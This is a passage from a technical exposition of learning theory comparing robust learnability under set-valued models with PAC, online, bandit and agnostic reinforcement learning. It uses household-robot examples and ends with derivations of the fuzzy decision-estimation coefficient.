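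In Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs, nature picks the next distribution after the learner has sampled its action. The learner may use randomised policies, but they don't improve its worst case. Matching pennies, written as a robust MDP of this kind, has a maximin value of 0, so a learner that loses every round has no regret.

Appel and Kosoy describe the games of Tian and colleagues as a special case of their own framework and present their regret bound as an improvement. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues object that the bound does not transfer to games with simultaneous moves, because the turn-based value is smaller and regret against it is a weaker measure. The same four researchers repeat the point in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026).

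The objection is correct about the comparison between the two bounds, but the turn-based value is still right for some applications. If a child can hear the robot coming down the hall and step into its path, the robot gains nothing by randomising between the hall and the kitchen. If the child has to pick a place to play before the robot sets off, randomising does help, and the turn-based benchmark is too low.

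### Mixed strategies as actions

The general definition of learnability also covers simultaneous moves. This can be derived from Appel and Kosoy's definitions, but it is not one of their theorems. The derivation relies on being free to choose what counts as an action.

In matching pennies, let the action be a number p between 0 and 1, the probability with which the learner shows heads. The draw that turns p into heads or tails takes place within the round, and the observation records the learner's side and whether the coins matched. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the four possible observations have these probabilities:

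| Learner's side | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | pq | p(1 − q) |
| Tails | (1 − p)(1 − q) | (1 − p)q |

Let M(p) contain the distributions for all q from 0 to 1. For a fixed p, every entry is a linear function of q, so M(p) is a line segment, which is closed and convex as the definition of an imprecise belief requires. Nature may know p and the whole history when it selects q, but q cannot depend on the outcome of the learner's draw. The guaranteed reward of p is

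min over q of [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = min(p, 1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2. The maximin value V_M is therefore 1/2, as in the simultaneous game. If the actions were heads and tails themselves, M(heads) and M(tails) would each have to allow every probability of a match, and V_M would be 0. An algorithm that randomised between them would still face an environment that responds to each draw.

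The same construction works for Markov games with a fixed starting state. The action is a randomised policy μ, and the observation is the trajectory without the opponent's moves. M(μ) contains every distribution over trajectories that μ and some opponent policy ν produce together, and all mixtures of these distributions. Dividing the total reward by H keeps it between 0 and 1 and makes V_M equal to V*/H. The learner's shortfall against this model is its Nash-value regret divided by H.

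Appel and Kosoy already use randomised policies as actions in their robust MDPs. Their value is lower because they let nature's rule depend on the drawn move, which enlarges the set M(μ). The weakness Liu and colleagues identified therefore lies in the sets that a robust MDP produces and does not affect the criterion of sub-linear worst-case regret.

Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs does not cover the smaller sets, which form a different hypothesis class with a higher benchmark. That class is also learnable. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, by an even stricter measure, is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In their setting, the opponent may choose its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's policy, as nature may in the construction above.

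### Empirical Nash-value regret

The stricter measure is empirical Nash-value regret, which Liu and colleagues introduced for opponents who play worse than they could. Its benchmark gives the opponent only the behaviour it actually showed. Let ν_t(h, s) be the distribution from which the opponent draws its move at step h and state s in episode t. Starting from the end of the episode, where the remaining value is zero, the empirical Nash value is

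V^emp_h(s) = max over p of min over t = 1, …, T of E[reward + V^emp_{h+1}(next state)],

where the learner draws its move from p and the opponent from ν_t(h, s). Empirical Nash-value regret is the sum over episodes of V^emp − V(μ_t, ν_t), with V^emp taken at the first step and the starting state.

The ordinary Nash value lets the opponent choose any distribution at each state, and the empirical value restricts it to at most T of them. A more restricted opponent can do less harm, so V^emp is at least V*, and empirical Nash-value regret is at least as large as Nash-value regret. It is also never larger than regret in hindsight. A policy that attains V^emp earns at least that much against each ν_t, because ν_t is among the combinations of behaviour that the minimum allows. The best fixed policy in hindsight therefore earns at least T · V^emp, and

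Nash-value regret ≤ empirical Nash-value regret ≤ regret in hindsight.

If the opponent uses the same policy ν in every episode, the minimum has only one candidate at each state. The recursion then computes the learner's best response to ν, so V^emp equals the maximum of V(μ, ν) over μ. In this case, empirical Nash-value regret equals regret in hindsight, which is the ordinary regret of a learner in a fixed Markov decision process.

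For the opponent who plays 500 games of rock and then 500 of paper, the empirical Nash value is 2/3 per game. The learner attains it by playing paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average against either move. The benchmarks for the 1,000 games are:

| Benchmark | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Value if the opponent sees each move | 0 |
| Nash value | 500 |
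| Empirical Nash value | 667 |
| Best fixed move in hindsight | 750 |

The exponential lower bound also does not apply to empirical Nash-value regret, because the minimum is taken over opponent behaviours that can combine parts of different episodes. In the lock game, each of the two final rooms will soon have been the bad one in at least one episode. These combinations then include one that gives the lower reward in both rooms, so V^emp falls to 1/2 − ε.

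Liu and colleagues note that Nash-value regret can also reproduce ordinary regret against a fixed opponent by treating the opponent as part of the environment and adding a dummy player with a single move. They reject this approach because it fails as soon as the opponent deviates slightly from its fixed policy. A hypothesis class of set-valued models can handle such deviations. For rock-paper-scissors, the class could contain one model that allows every move and another that excludes scissors. Both models are true of the opponent above, and the one without scissors has a maximin value of 2/3. An algorithm with sub-linear worst-case regret on this class must therefore average at least 2/3 against this opponent in the long run.

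The same reasoning applies to Markov games with a fixed starting state if the opponent's policies do not depend on the learner's play. Consider the model that allows the opponent, at each state, only the distributions it used there and their mixtures. V^emp is the maximin value of this model before division by H. If the class contains all models of this form, low worst-case regret implies low empirical Nash-value regret. Still, no such class can guarantee the hindsight benchmark of 3/4 per game. A set-valued model constrains every round in the same way, so it cannot represent the fact that the opponent will play rock in exactly half of the games. Any true model must allow both rock and paper in every game, and no strategy guarantees more than 2/3 against such a model.

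## Differences from PAC, online and bandit learnability

The standard definitions of learnability differ in what they fix in advance, what nature may choose, what benchmark the learner must match, what the learner observes and how quickly its losses must shrink. The robust criterion fixes a class of set-valued models and requires regret of at most C · T^p against each model's maximin value.

### PAC learnability: independent samples

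Suppose the robot looks at the fill level x of a cup, a number between 0 and 1, and predicts whether the tea will spill on the way (y = 1) or not (y = 0). It starts with a class 𝓕 of functions that assign a label to every level. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, nature fixes one distribution P over pairs (x, y) and draws n examples from it independently. Let err_P(f) be the probability that f mislabels a new pair from P. The class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, which turns the n examples into a function f̂_n, satisfies

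max over P of { E[err_P(f̂_n)] − min over f in 𝓕 of err_P(f) } → 0 as n → ∞.

Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, recall that this holds exactly when the class has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the functions in 𝓕 can label in every possible way. If it is finite, the learner can choose a function that makes the fewest errors on the examples.

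Let 𝓕 contain all threshold rules, each of which predicts a spill when the level exceeds some θ. For any single cup, some threshold predicts a spill and another predicts no spill. But no threshold predicts that a cup filled to 0.3 will spill and one filled to 0.6 will not, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose some threshold is always right, and the robot sets its own threshold at the highest level that has not yet spilled. After n cups, it misjudges the next one only if that cup is the fullest non-spilling cup of the n + 1. By symmetry, the probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1). Over 1,000 cups, the robot makes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, mistakes on average.

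### Online learnability: arbitrary sequences

Online learning drops the fixed distribution. In each round t, the learner draws a function f_t and an adversary picks an outcome z_t, such as a level and a label. The adversary knows all earlier moves but not the current draw. The learner then sees z_t and suffers a loss ℓ(f_t, z_t), which in classification is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, call a class online learnable if regret per round tends to zero or below in the worst case:

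limsup over T of (1/T) · min over learners, max over adversaries of E[Σ_t ℓ(f_t, z_t) − min over f in 𝓕 of Σ_t ℓ(f, z_t)] ≤ 0.

As in the robust definition, the learner may use a different algorithm for each T. However, this definition compares the learner with the best function in hindsight and does not require a power law.

Thresholds are not online learnable. The adversary presents a half-full cup and tosses a coin to decide whether it spills. If it spills, θ must be below 0.5, and the adversary fills the next cup to 0.25. If not, it fills the next cup to 0.75. The adversary keeps halving the interval of possible thresholds and tossing a coin for each label. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, or 500 times in 1,000 rounds, although a single threshold fits all the labels.

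The sequence of cups forms a binary tree, in which each label leads to a different next point. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree for which every path of labels agrees with some function in the class. The dimension is infinite for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. If the robot's sensor distinguishes only 1,023 levels, there are 1,024 different threshold rules and the dimension is 10. Littlestone introduced it in 1987 for problems where some function in the class is always right. According to *A Combinatorial Characterization of Supervised Online Learnability* (2023), later work showed that it also characterises online binary classification without that assumption.

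Much of the added difficulty comes from dependence on the past. Dawid and Tewari studied data from arbitrary stochastic processes, where the distribution of the next example may depend on all earlier ones. They compared a learner's average loss under these changing distributions with that of the best function in the class. They found that a class is learnable in this setting exactly when it is online learnable.

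### Online classification as a robust problem

Online classification in which some function is always right is a special case of the robust criterion. This follows from Appel and Kosoy's definitions but is not one of their stated results.

Let the action be a predictor g, which may be any function from points to labels. The observation is a labelled point (x, y), and the reward is 1 if g(x) = y and 0 otherwise. For each f in 𝓕, let M_f(g) contain every distribution over pairs (x, y) for which y = f(x) with probability 1. This set is the same for every g. It is convex because a mixture of such distributions also satisfies y = f(x) with probability 1, and it is closed in total variation distance.

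A learner that plays f earns 1 in every round whatever points nature chooses, so the maximin value is 1. The regret is therefore

REG(π, M_f, T) = the largest expected number of mistakes in T rounds,

where the maximum is over all environments that label every point by f. Nature may see the chosen predictor before it picks the point, which an online adversary may not do.

Suppose the Littlestone dimension is at least T. Nature can then toss T coins in advance and follow the corresponding path through a tree of depth T. The learner picks each predictor without knowing the toss that decides the label, so it makes T/2 mistakes on average. At least one sequence of tosses therefore causes T/2 or more expected mistakes. Some f in the class agrees with that sequence, and the environment that presents the points on its path in order is consistent with M_f. If the dimension is infinite, this holds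 for every T, so the worst-case regret is at least T/2 and the class is unlearnable in the robust sense too.

If the dimension is a finite number d, the learner can keep its total number of mistakes below a fixed constant. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) recounts this theorem of Littlestone's. The learner keeps a list of the functions that agree with all labels so far. For each point x, it splits the list by the label each function gives x and predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. A mistake leaves only the other part, which must have a lower dimension than the whole list. Otherwise both parts would contain trees of the full depth, and joining them under x would give a deeper tree. After d mistakes the dimension is 0, and the remaining functions agree on every point.

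The worst-case regret therefore lies between min(d, T)/2 and d, even if nature sees each predictor first. The regret of such a class is either bounded or at least T/2, so requiring a power law in the definition makes no difference here.

The actions available to the learner can determine whether a class is learnable. Let 𝓕 contain one function for each natural number i, which labels i with 1 and everything else with 0. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a 1 makes at most one mistake. If the learner may only play functions from 𝓕, nature can present the point i with label 0 whenever the learner plays the function for a wrong i. The learner then makes a mistake and rules out only one function each time, as in the class with one arm for each natural number, so 𝓕 is unlearnable under this restriction.

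PAC classification with a perfect function fits the same format. For each f and each distribution P over points, let M_{f,P}(g) contain one distribution, which draws x from P and labels it by f. These are ordinary models with the same actions, rewards and maximin value as before. A class is again learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, P can be uniform over 2T points on which every pattern of labels is possible. In every round, at least half of these points have not been drawn before, so for some labelling the learner makes at least T/4 mistakes on average. In this format, PAC and online learnability differ only in the sets, which contain one distribution per action for PAC and every correctly labelled distribution for online learning. For the robot's thresholds, the larger sets raise the worst-case number of mistakes in 1,000 rounds from at most 7.5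 to at least 500.

### Bandit learnability

A classifier sees the correct label even after a wrong prediction, but a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it played. Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, start from a class 𝓕 of reward functions, each of which assigns every arm a reward between 0 and 1. Nature picks one function f at the start and keeps it. The class is no-regret learnable if some algorithm satisfies

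(1/T) · max over f in 𝓕 of { T · sup_a f(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] } → 0 as T → ∞.

Under another definition, the learner must name an arm within ε of the best after a bounded number of pulls. Hanneke and Yang prove that the same classes are learnable under both definitions when rewards have no noise. The same algorithm need not be good at both tasks. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) construct noisy problems in which the most informative arms have low rewards. Any algorithm that finds the best arm in these problems with close to the fewest possible pulls has regret proportional to that number, while another algorithm achieves regret of order √T.

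In the robust setting, a noise-free bandit is a class of ordinary models, where M_f(a) contains only the distribution that gives the reward f(a) with certainty. For this class, robust learnability and bandit learnability differ only in the required rate, since they use the same comparator.

VC and Littlestone dimension have no equally simple counterpart for bandits. Both have a property that Ben-David and colleagues called finite character, which means that a finite set of points and the labels that the functions give them are enough to prove that the dimension is at least d. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no dimension with this property characterises noise-free bandit learnability. They take a class of dimension at least d and a finite set of arms that proves it, then pick an arm outside the set and change each function's reward there to a number that encodes that function's best arm.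 The rewards on the finite set stay the same, so the dimension is still at least d, but the learner now needs at most two pulls, one to read the code and one to try the encoded arm.

This problem also arises under the robust criterion. The modified classes are hypothesis classes of ordinary models, and their worst-case regret is at most 2 for all T and d. So no dimension of finite character can give a lower bound on worst-case regret that grows with d.

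Hanneke and Yang had already found a class of reward functions on the real numbers whose learnability is undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute it. They built the class from a problem in which a learner sees random samples and must find a set with nearly the largest possible probability. The rewards of some arms encode such samples, and the rewards of others encode the probabilities of the sets. The result covers regret that grows more slowly than T but does not directly settle the same question for power-law regret.

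These constructions encode large amounts of information in exact rewards, and noise can destroy it. Brukhim and colleagues give a class with infinitely many arms in which one pull of a special arm reveals the best arm. With any amount of Gaussian noise, the class becomes unlearnable. In a version with K ordinary arms, one pull is still enough if the noise is small enough, but noise of variance 1 raises the number of pulls needed to order K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million arms, K^(2/3) is 10,000.

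For arbitrary bounded noise, Hanneke and Wang do have a complete characterisation. Their generalised maximin volume at scale α is

γ(α) = sup over p of inf over f in 𝓕 of P[f(a) ≥ sup f − α],

where the learner draws the arm a from the distribution p. A stochastic noisy bandit class is learnable exactly when γ(α) is positive for every α between 0 and 1. If γ(α) is 0.01, a few hundred random arms will almost certainly include one within α of the best, and the learner can then treat them as a finite bandit. In the class with one arm for each natural number, every distribution gives some arms arbitrarily little probability, so the volume is zero.

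The volume determines whether a class is learnable, but not exactly how many pulls are needed. The known lower bound is of order log(1/γ) and the upper bound is of order 1/(γε²) up to logarithmic factors, so the gap between them is exponential. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) also characterises learnability for structured bandits, using a fractional covering number.

Limited feedback alone does not prevent a combinatorial dimension from characterising learnability. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023) shows that a version of the Littlestone dimension does so for online classification with bandit feedback. Hanneke and Yang likewise find a combinatorial measure for noise-free bandits whose rewards are all 0 or 1. Because these rewards take only two values, the reward from one pull cannot encode which arm is best.

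If the adversary may pick a new reward function from 𝓕 in each round, the learner has to match the best arm in hindsight. Hanneke and Wang prove that learning then requires a positive volume for the convex hull of 𝓕, which contains all averages of functions in 𝓕. In their example, the arms are numbered from 0 to 1, and every function gives a reward of 1 on half of the arms and 0 on the rest. If the function never changes, learning is easy because a random arm is a best arm with probability 1/2. But an adversary can switch at random between two functions that both give 1 at a single hidden arm, while at every other arm one gives 1 and the other gives 0. Every other arm then gives 1/2 on average, and the learner has almost no chance of finding the hidden arm.

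Under the robust criterion, learnability depends on which models the designer includes. If each model fixes one of these reward functions, the class is learnable, and neither function's model is true of the alternating adversary. The designer could also add, for every arm, a model in which that arm always gives reward 1 and the others are unconstrained. The model for the hidden arm would then be true, with a maximin value of 1, and the larger class would be unlearnable.

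### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Agnostic reinforcement learning also avoids the assumption that the learner can describe its environment. In the version of Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, the learner starts with a class Π of policies and no model of the environment. After a number of episodes that depends on Π, ε and δ but not on the environment, it must output a policy π̂ with

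V(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of V(π) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V(π) is the expected total reward of π in the true MDP. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such guarantees as free of assumptions on nature. They still assume that one MDP governs every episode.

With A actions, S states and H steps, some policy classes Π require at least order min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε² episodes, even if the learner can query a simulator. Jia and colleagues measure a policy class by its spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies can reach at one step of any deterministic MDP. This number characterises learnability when the learner has a simulator. They also construct a class with bounded spanning capacity that requires more than polynomially many episodes when the learner has no simulator. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*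 (Li, 2026) proves that the difficulty can persist even when Π contains an optimal policy and the learner may restart from a well-spread set of states.

Because the MDP is fixed, the learner can use one set of episodes to test every policy in Π. If it makes every move at random, its moves match those of any given deterministic policy on average in one episode out of A^H. Reweighting these episodes gives an estimate of each policy's value, and the learner needs on the order of A^H · ln|Π|/ε² episodes in total. With two moves and five steps, A^H is 32. For the robot's 2^50 policies, ln|Π| is about 35, so around 1,100/ε² episodes are enough, up to a constant factor. Trying the policies one by one would take about 10^15/ε² episodes.

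Set-valued models can express the same comparator, but the advantage of random episodes disappears. This too is a derivation. For each policy π in Π and each value v, take a model that requires π to earn at least v on average in every episode and leaves every other policy unconstrained. In any fixed MDP, a learner with low regret on this class does nearly as well as the best policy in Π. But nature may respond to the chosen policy, and moving at random is a different policy from π, so random episodes give the learner no information about π. The class is learnable with regret of order √(|Π| T) if Π is finite, and unlearnable if Π is infinite. Sharing information between policies requires models that constrain the environment further, as robust MDPs do.

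| Notion | Fixed in advance | Nature's choice | Comparator | Feedback | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | Class of functions | One distribution, then independent draws | Best function for that distribution | Labelled examples | Excess error tends to 0 |
| Online | Class of functions and a loss | Each outcome, given the past | Best function in hindsight | The full outcome | Regret per round tends to 0 or below |
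| Stochastic bandit | Class of reward functions | One reward function | Best arm | Reward of the chosen arm | Regret per round tends to 0 |
| Agnostic RL | Class of policies | One MDP | Best policy in the class | Trajectories | Error ε after a bounded number of episodes |
| Robust | Class of set-valued models | A true model, then a distribution from its set, given the past and the current action | Maximin value of the true model | An observation | Regret at most C · T^p with p < 1 |

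### When models are sets

In the classification example, the models M_f allow any points but fix the label of each one. If a child bumps a nearly empty cup and it spills, that single event can make all the threshold models false. A more tolerant model M_{f,η} allows every distribution for which f is wrong with probability at most η. It doesn't specify when the bumps happen or which cups they affect, so the class doesn't need to include a description of the child.

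This tolerance lowers the benchmark. Playing f guarantees a reward of 1 − η, and no other predictor guarantees more, so the maximin value is 1 − η. If f is right for 500 rounds and then wrong with probability 0.4 for another 500, M_{f,η} is true only for η ≥ 0.4. The benchmark from f is therefore 600 correct predictions, although f averages 800. An online learner compared with f in hindsight would have to come close to 800.

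Several models can also be true with no way to choose between them. If nobody fills a cup to a level between 0.6 and 0.7, the thresholds 0.6 and 0.7 are both always right. A PAC learner can ignore this gap, because levels that rarely appear among many independent samples will also be rare later. Under set-valued models, nature can avoid the gap for 900 rounds and then present only cups from inside it. A robot that settled on the wrong threshold after those 900 rounds would misjudge every later cup.

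## Measuring how hard a class is: the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient

VC and Littlestone dimension depend only on the patterns of labels that a class can produce. A measure for bandits and reinforcement learning also has to account for the learner's actions, which affect both the reward it receives and the information it gets. In 2021 Foster and colleagues proposed the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) as such a measure for ordinary models. Appel and Kosoy adapted it to set-valued models and called their version the fuzzy DEC.

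### Earning or learning

Suppose nobody else is at home, and the robot's current estimate M̄ is that the tea arrives with probability 0.7 through the hall and 0.5 through the kitchen. Its class contains M̄ and one other model, M′, which gives the hall the same probability but raises the kitchen's to 0.9. A robot that always takes the hall loses nothing if M̄ is true. If M′ is true, it loses 0.2 per round and never learns this, because both models give the same probability for the hall.

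Kitchen trips would expose the error, and how quickly they do so depends on how much the two predictions differ. The DEC measures this difference with the Hellinger distance D. For two distributions μ and ν on a finite set, its square is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ_o √(μ(o)ν(o)).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, it is 1 − √0.45 − √0.05, or about 0.106. (In the papers on ordinary models, D² is twice as large, which changes only constants.)

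Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, defined the constrained DEC as

dec^c_ε(𝓗, M̄) = min over p of max over M in 𝓗 { V_M − E_{a∼p}[f_M(a)] : E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε² }.

Here p is a probability distribution over actions, f_M(a) is the expected reward of action a under M, and V_M is the largest expected reward under M. The learner picks p to minimize the largest regret among models whose predictions, averaged over p, stay within ε of the estimate. If no model is that close, the value is zero. More distant models are excluded because the learner would soon tell them apart from the estimate by observing the results of its actions.

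In the robot example, let ε² be 0.001. If the robot goes through the kitchen with probability x, the average squared distance between M̄ and M′ is 0.106x, which exceeds 0.001 once x is above 0.0095. If x is smaller, M′ remains within the cutoff, and the robot risks losing nearly 0.2 per round under M′. If x is just above 0.0095, only M̄ remains within the cutoff, and the robot loses about 0.2 × 0.0095 per round under M̄. The coefficient is therefore about 0.0019.

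A learner cannot reliably tell two models apart until the squared distances, summed over the rounds, reach order 1, so the relevant ε after T rounds is about 1/√T. Under a mild condition, Foster, Golowich and Han prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret on a class of ordinary models is at least about T times the coefficient at this ε. They also give an algorithm whose regret is at most about T times the coefficient at a larger ε, which is √(ln|𝓗|/T) for a finite class. The following values omit constants and logarithmic factors.

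| Class of ordinary models | Coefficient | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with A arms | ε√A | √(AT) |
| Linear bandits with d features | ε√d | √(dT) |
| Bandits on a d-dimensional cube whose mean reward changes gradually (Lipschitz) | ε^(2/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |
| A arms with noise-free rewards of 0 or 1 | constant for ε ≥ 1/√A, zero below | min(A, T) |

The upper bound has a larger ε because it includes the difficulty of estimating the model, which the coefficient leaves out. In linear bandits, for example, the best possible regret is of order d√T, so the lower bound in the table is too small by a factor of √d. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* uses a fractional covering number to include the difficulty of estimation in lower bounds of this kind.

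The coefficient of a whole class is the largest value over all estimates M̄, including averages of several models. An average may lie outside the class, and in that case the formula is applied to the class with M̄ added. Foster, Golowich and Han prove that such estimates also raise the lower bound, so an algorithm cannot avoid their effect.

The 2021 paper used an offset form of the coefficient, which has no cutoff:

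min over p of max over M in 𝓗 of E_{a∼p}[V_M − f_M(a) − γ · D²(M̄(a), M(a))].

The offset DEC considers every model in the class but subtracts γ times the model's squared distance from the estimate. For a bandit with A arms, its value is of order A/γ. The constrained DEC is at most the minimum over γ of max(offset DEC, 0) + γε². For the bandit, the minimum of A/γ + γε² is 2ε√A, which agrees with the table up to a constant. In general, the constrained DEC can be smaller than this bound.

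### Adversarial models and the convex hull

These results assume that the same ordinary model is true in every round. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) lets an adversary choose a new model from the class in each round and compares the learner with the best fixed decision in hindsight. It shows that the DEC still governs regret if it is computed for the convex hull of the class, which contains all mixtures of its models.

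Low regret requires a small coefficient for the convex hull, because the adversary can fix a mixture of models and draw from it independently in every round. The learner cannot distinguish this from facing the mixture as a single fixed model. The authors find it more surprising that a small coefficient for the convex hull is also enough for low regret against every other adversary. Suppose there are finitely many decisions, and the class includes a model in which all of them earn the same. Then some algorithm has regret of order T^p with p < 1 if the offset DEC of the convex hull falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ, and no algorithm does if the offset DEC falls more slowly than every such power.

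For bandits with A arms, taking the convex hull adds no new models, because a mixture of bandits is another bandit. The coefficient therefore stays at order A/γ, which explains why adversarial bandits are only slightly harder than ordinary ones.

A mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides before each morning whether the children are at home. A spill makes it more likely that they are, so the robot has reason to expect another, even if it is back in the same state. The current state and move therefore no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next. Researchers call such mixtures latent MDPs.

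With A moves, S states and H steps, the coefficient of the MDPs themselves is at most a polynomial in S, A and H, divided by γ. For their convex hull, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues prove a lower bound of A^min(S−1, H)/(24γ) when γ is at least A^min(S−1, H)/6. With two moves, 30 steps and 31 states, the coefficient is therefore at least 1/4 for every γ up to 100 million, even though the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Liu, Wang and Jin found the same exponential barrier for regret in hindsight.

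Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, call the adversarial coefficient "often vacuous" for MDPs. They study a milder setting where the transition probabilities are fixed and only the rewards are adversarial. An earlier variant, the optimistic DEC, makes estimation easier by having the learner estimate expected future rewards instead of whole models, but it relies on optimism for exploration. Their Dig-DEC uses only information gain for exploration. It is never larger than the optimistic DEC, and it also works with adversarial rewards if they are linear in known features. For ordinary MDPs, their methods improve regret bounds from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) in one standard setting and from T^(2/3) to √T in another. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) adapts the DEC to contextual bandits, where the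 learner sees some information before each choice, for learners that estimate rewards offline.

### Three changes for set-valued models

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, a true model stays true in every round, so their coefficient ranges over the models in 𝓗, not mixtures of them. The constrained DEC still needs three changes to fit set-valued models.

A model's prediction for an action is now a set, so the formula needs a distance between sets. Appel and Kosoy define a one-sided distance from an imprecise belief Ψ to another, Φ:

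D(Ψ→Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is measured from the member of Ψ farthest from Φ, so it is zero whenever Ψ is contained in Φ. Suppose the robot estimates that the kitchen's success probability is between 0.8 and 0.9, and a model allows anything from 0.5 to 0.9. The distance from the estimate to the model is zero because the model allows every probability in the estimate, so no amount of data that fits the estimate would rule the model out. The squared distance from the model to the estimate is about 0.051, because the model allows a success probability of 0.5, which lies outside the estimate.

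The second change concerns the learner's reward. In the constrained DEC, E_{a∼p}[f_M(a)] is what the learner expects to earn if M is true. For a set-valued model, f_M(a) is only the worst-case expected reward, and the learner may in fact earn much more. In the earlier two-arm example, M₁ leaves arm 2 unconstrained, so its worst-case reward there is 0. If arm 2 actually pays 90% of the time, each pull beats M₁'s benchmark of 0.7, yet the old formula would count a regret of 0.7. Appel and Kosoy therefore use the reward expected under the estimate, and the regret term becomes

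V_M − E_{a∼p}[f_M̄(a)].

This substitution changes little for ordinary models, because a small Hellinger distance forces the two expected rewards to be close. But with set-valued models, it makes the coefficient depend on rewards that the estimate may overstate, so the estimation method has to keep these errors small.

The third change replaces the hard cutoff at ε. A typical estimator keeps the total squared distance over all rounds small, but in any one round the true model may lie well beyond the cutoff. The p that minimises the constrained DEC then guarantees nothing about regret against that model. Foster, Golowich and Han call this problem false exclusion. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) likewise requires, among other conditions for a guarantee, that the models being compared include the true one throughout the run. For ordinary models, Foster, Golowich and Han solve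 the problem by dividing the rounds into epochs of doubling length and using each epoch's data to narrow the class for the next. Appel and Kosoy found that this algorithm did not carry over well to set-valued models.

They soften the cutoff instead. Nature no longer picks one model but gives each model M a weight w(M) ≥ 0, with a total of at most 1. The fuzzy DEC is

dec^f_ε(𝓗, M̄) = min over p of max over w { Σ_M w(M) · (V_M − E_{a∼p}[f_M̄(a)]) : Σ_M w(M) · E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a)→M(a))] ≤ ε² }.

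A model at an average squared distance of ε² or less can receive the full weight of 1. At 2ε² it can receive a weight of 1/2, so half of its regret still counts, and at 10ε² a tenth still counts. If p attains the minimum and the coefficient is c, it follows that every model M in the class satisfies

V_M − E_{a∼p}[f_M̄(a)] ≤ c · max(1, E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a)→M(a))]/ε²).

The regret bound is therefore weaker for models farther from the estimate, but it never disappears. The coefficient of the class, dec^f_ε(𝓗), is the largest value of dec^f_ε(𝓗, M̄) over all estimates M̄.

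### Two propositions about the coefficient

The offset form for set-valued models is

dec^o_γ(𝓗, M̄) = min over p of max over M in 𝓗 { V_M − E_{a∼p}[f_M̄(a)] − γ · E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a)→M(a))] }.

Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 1 links the two forms. If 𝓗 is compact, a technical condition that every finite class satisfies, then

dec^f_ε(𝓗, M̄) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { max(dec^o_γ(𝓗, M̄), 0) + γε² }.

The weights make this relation an equality, whereas for the constrained DEC of ordinary models it was only an inequality. To prove the equality, Appel and Kosoy replace the constraint on w with a penalty. Nature may choose any weights, but its payoff is reduced by γ times the amount by which their average squared distance exceeds ε², and the learner's side chooses γ. If the weights break the constraint, a large enough γ makes nature's payoff as low as desired, so nature does best to satisfy it.

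The payoff is linear in the weights and linear in γ, so by Sion's minimax theorem γ can be chosen before the weights without changing the value. Once p and γ are fixed, nature's best response to a linear payoff is to put weight 1 on a single model or no weight on any. After the learner minimises over p, the first option gives the offset DEC plus γε², and the second gives γε² alone.

Proposition 2 concerns estimates that are themselves sets. For every set-valued estimate M̄, there is a single-valued estimate θ̄, consistent with M̄, whose coefficient is at least as large:

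dec^f_ε(𝓗, M̄) ≤ dec^f_ε(𝓗, θ̄).

For each action a, the proof takes θ̄(a) to be the distribution in M̄(a) with the lowest expected reward. The regret terms stay the same, because f_M̄(a) was already this lowest expected reward. The distances cannot increase, because the one-sided distance from a set is the distance from its farthest member. All weights that satisfied the constraint still do, so nature has at least as many options as before.

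For example, suppose an estimate puts the kitchen's success probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and a model fixes it at 0.5. The squared distance between them is 0.106. Replacing the interval with its worst member, 0.5, reduces this distance to zero. To bound the coefficient of a class, it is therefore enough to consider estimates with one distribution per action, even though the models are sets.

### A calculation with N arms

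Suppose there are N arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Under model M_i, arm i gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.7 in every round, and the other arms are unconstrained. Every model's maximin value is 0.7. The learner estimates that every arm always gives a reward of 0. Then f_M̄(a) is 0 for every arm, so the regret term is 0.7 for every model, whatever p is.

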